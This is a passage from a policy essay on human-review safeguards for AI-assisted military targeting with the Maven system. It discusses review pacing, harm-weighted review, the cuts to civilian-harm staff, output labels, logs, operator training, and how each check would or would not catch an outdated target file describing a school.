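Commanders may not see a good option if the planning software never generates it, and a single recommendation encourages them to answer only yes or no. Requiring several options helps only if they differ in ways that matter, such as the objective or the timing, and not just in the route taken to the same hill at the same hour.

A simple rule is that the list must include one plan that uses different means, one with different timing, and the choice to wait or do nothing. Officers should also write down one option of their own before they open the software's list. Language models often rejected a fixed set of choices when "None of the above" was available, which suggests that such an option has some value, although nobody has shown that it improves military decisions. Three options take about three times as long to read as one, and a staff that has already made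 up its mind can fill the rest of the list with bad plans.

If a school has been mislabeled as a military target, most of the variety among the options is useless, because a larger bomb, a smaller bomb and a night attack would all hit the school. Only the option to wait gives anyone time to discover the error.

### A pace that reviewers can keep

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein says that armed forces mainly use these targeting systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If armed forces measure success by the number of recommendations, they will want to remove review because it slows them down.

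The software should send targets no faster than the reviewers can properly check them. If it sends 150 an hour to a team that can properly review 120, after ten hours 300 targets are waiting and a new one waits two and a half hours. Reviewers facing a growing queue are likely to shorten the review, so the software should hold back its lowest-ranked targets before a backlog forms.

Careful review is more feasible than the rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour suggests, because actual strikes came much more slowly. Twenty people could have spent ten minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours, and the staff assembled that list before the war. At the later average of 340 targets a day, about seven reviewers working eight-hour shifts would have been enough. If each review took half an hour, to allow for a new image of the site, the number would rise to about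 21.

Examining three recommendations for every strike would take three times as many people, and targets do not arrive at a steady rate. Even so, the figures suggest that time for review was short partly because of a choice about staffing.

### More review where more civilians could die

Armies can't give every target the same attention, so it makes sense to send strikes with high expected civilian harm to more senior officers and require more evidence for them. But a rule that relies only on the casualty estimate fails in the Minab case, because the estimate depends on how the target is labeled. A school labeled as a naval base appears to contain no civilians, so it gets the lightest review.

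A better trigger includes the chance that the label is wrong:

$$E = (1-q)\,c_{\text{right}} + q\,c_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $q$ is the chance of a wrong label, and the two values of $c$ are the civilian casualties expected if the label is right and if it is wrong. Suppose a file is seven years old, 7 percent of such files are wrong, and a building of that size could hold 200 civilians if it were a school. The expected harm is then 14 casualties, even though the label implies zero. If a recent check cuts $q$ to 0.1 percent, the expected harm falls to 0.2, and the target can go through the ordinary review.

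The second casualty figure is a guess, and at first many buildings in a city would trigger a closer look. Someone also has to know where civilians live, study and shelter, which was the job of the offices the Pentagon cut.

### The civilian-harm staff

After several botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted an action plan on civilian harm in 2022. Just Security describes how the plan placed specialists in the regional commands to analyze the civilian environment around a target before a strike and assess the harm afterward. They worked alongside commanders to refine targeting, according to the Daily Herald. The advocacy group CIVIC (2024) found that the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 posts by 2024. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence supplied research and training.

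In February 2025, Pentagon officials proposed eliminating the center or shrinking it severely. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but commands had already begun moving people to other jobs. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the center went from 40 people to nine during 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the wider mission was gone by March 2026.

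This work included checking reports of civilian casualties. Adm. Brad Cooper told lawmakers in May that nine of the ten people who did it at Central Command had moved to new positions within the past year, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. On the same day, according to The Intercept (2026), Cooper dismissed reports of civilian casualties in Iran and said the United States had no means to corroborate some of them.

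The program had problems before the cuts. The inspector general found that the program's steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for which tasks until December 2024. Only three of ten commands could show that they had even partly considered the civilian environment in their operational or contingency plans. The Pentagon says it still complies with the law because the center remains open with full-time staff.

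Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths. Some had worked on it, so they have a stake in that judgment, and no published evidence shows that a full team would have examined the Minab site. Specialists can stop a strike only if the commander has to wait for them, and one defense official told Turse that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed center.

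Turse reports that the center has developed an AI assistant that cut the time for an assessment by 97 percent in an exercise. At that rate, ten hours of work would take 18 minutes, and the center's nine staff badly need the time. But the center also scrapped its database of civilian-harm records, so the assistant may have fewer records to draw on.

### Labels, logs and incident records

Without a label marking a sentence or ranking as machine output, an officer may mistake a model's summary for an analyst's independent finding and count it as a second source. The label has to remain when the text is copied into a briefing slide. The Senate's intelligence bill would require labels visible to all users, according to *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office. Labels take almost no effort to add, but users may stop noticing them once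 most of the screen carries one. They would not have helped at Minab, where people wrote the false entry.

Logs don't stop the first bad strike either. They let investigators reconstruct it. A useful log would keep:

- the version of the software and the settings behind the ranking
- every record the software used, with its date
- what the officer saw, and for how long
- which warnings appeared and who overrode them
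- the recommendations that officers refused.

Logs are cheap to store, but they may record in detail the eleven seconds a junior officer spent on a decision and omit the commander who set the pace. They should therefore include orders about targets and deadlines. Investigators outside the command also need access to the logs, because commanders have a reason not to examine them.

An incident record collects such cases so that other headquarters can learn from them. The Army was building a shared platform for civilian-harm data, due to open on October 1, 2025, but then stopped funding it. The inspector general reports that the platform was still unusable when users tested it, so restoring the funding would not immediately produce a working system.

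Public databases are a poor substitute, because those built from AI-generated summaries of news coverage can show that something happened but seldom why. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an incident monitor entry with such a summary, treats Maven's recommendations as the cause of the school bombing, which officials still dispute.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) goes further, proposing a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. It notes that no rule requires these, although Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Halting every strike during a war could get soldiers killed. A narrower pause, covering fixed sites with files as old as the one that failed in the Minab strike, would avoid most of that risk. It could have begun within hours of the strike, when some Pentagon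 personnel reportedly already knew who was responsible.

### Eight hours of training

Training can correct the belief that Maven flags outdated records, but the Army started it late. A week of lessons for future instructors ended on February 27, 2026, the day before the war began. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026) reports that instructors were then developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for operators, and that the Army's staff college planned to add Maven to its core curriculum.

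Crews of older automated weapons spent weeks learning how their systems fail before they were allowed to operate them, according to Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who once had authority to launch Tomahawks. She compares Maven to those weapons in an account by Katrina Manson that the Ukrainian site Hvylya relays from *WIRED*. "I think Maven is a weapons system," Probasco said, and Gen. Christopher Donahue, a four-star Army commander, fully agreed.

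The Pentagon says that Maven is not a weapon, and Palantir officials argue that sending coordinates to a fighter jet does not release a bomb. One expert called this "a distinction without a difference". The pilot does still have to act, but a pilot who receives only coordinates depends on whoever sent them.

The Army can decide how to train Maven's users without settling what to call the system. Anyone who uses Maven to nominate or approve targets could train to the standard of a weapon crew, while others, such as budget officers, could take the short course. The longer course should include planted errors such as an outdated file, a missing no-strike entry and a ranking that doesn't account for cloud cover. Training 1,000 operators for two weeks would take about 40 working years, making this one of the more time-consuming safeguards here. The evidence for it is indirect, since the West Point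 study did not test whether training had made the cadets harder to mislead.

### One old file

Suppose a file describes a building as a naval barracks. An analyst last examined it eight years ago. The navy has since moved out and a school has moved in, but the building is now on a list of 1,000 targets for the first day of a war.

| Check | Catches the school if | Misses it if |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year age limit | the analyst has to look at a new image | a commander waives the limit, or the analyst confirms the old label with a click |
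| No-strike list | someone has added the school | nobody has |
| Public map | the map shows the school | the map is blank or out of date |
| Second AI check | it uses the map or a new image | it rereads the file |
| Dates shown on screen | the officer has time to ask for a new image | the officer has 72 seconds |
| Judging first | the evidence includes a recent image | it includes only the old one |
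| Distinct options | the officer chooses to wait and someone investigates | every option is a way to hit the building |
| Slower pace | the officer uses the time to find new evidence | the officer rereads the file |
| Harm-based review | the estimate allows for a wrong label | it trusts the label |
| Machine-output label | never, because a person wrote the entry | always |
| Training | the operator knows that the software may not check dates, and asks | the operator assumes that it does |
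| Logs and incident records | the next staff learns from this strike | this is the first strike |

An analyst would most likely catch the error at the age limit, when opening a new image and seeing a playground. The map offers the next good chance to catch it. If the analyst misses 10 percent of such schools, the map check misses 30 percent, and the misses are unrelated, three schools in 100 get past both. If the commander waives the age limit to meet the deadline, only the map check remains, and 30 in 100 get through.
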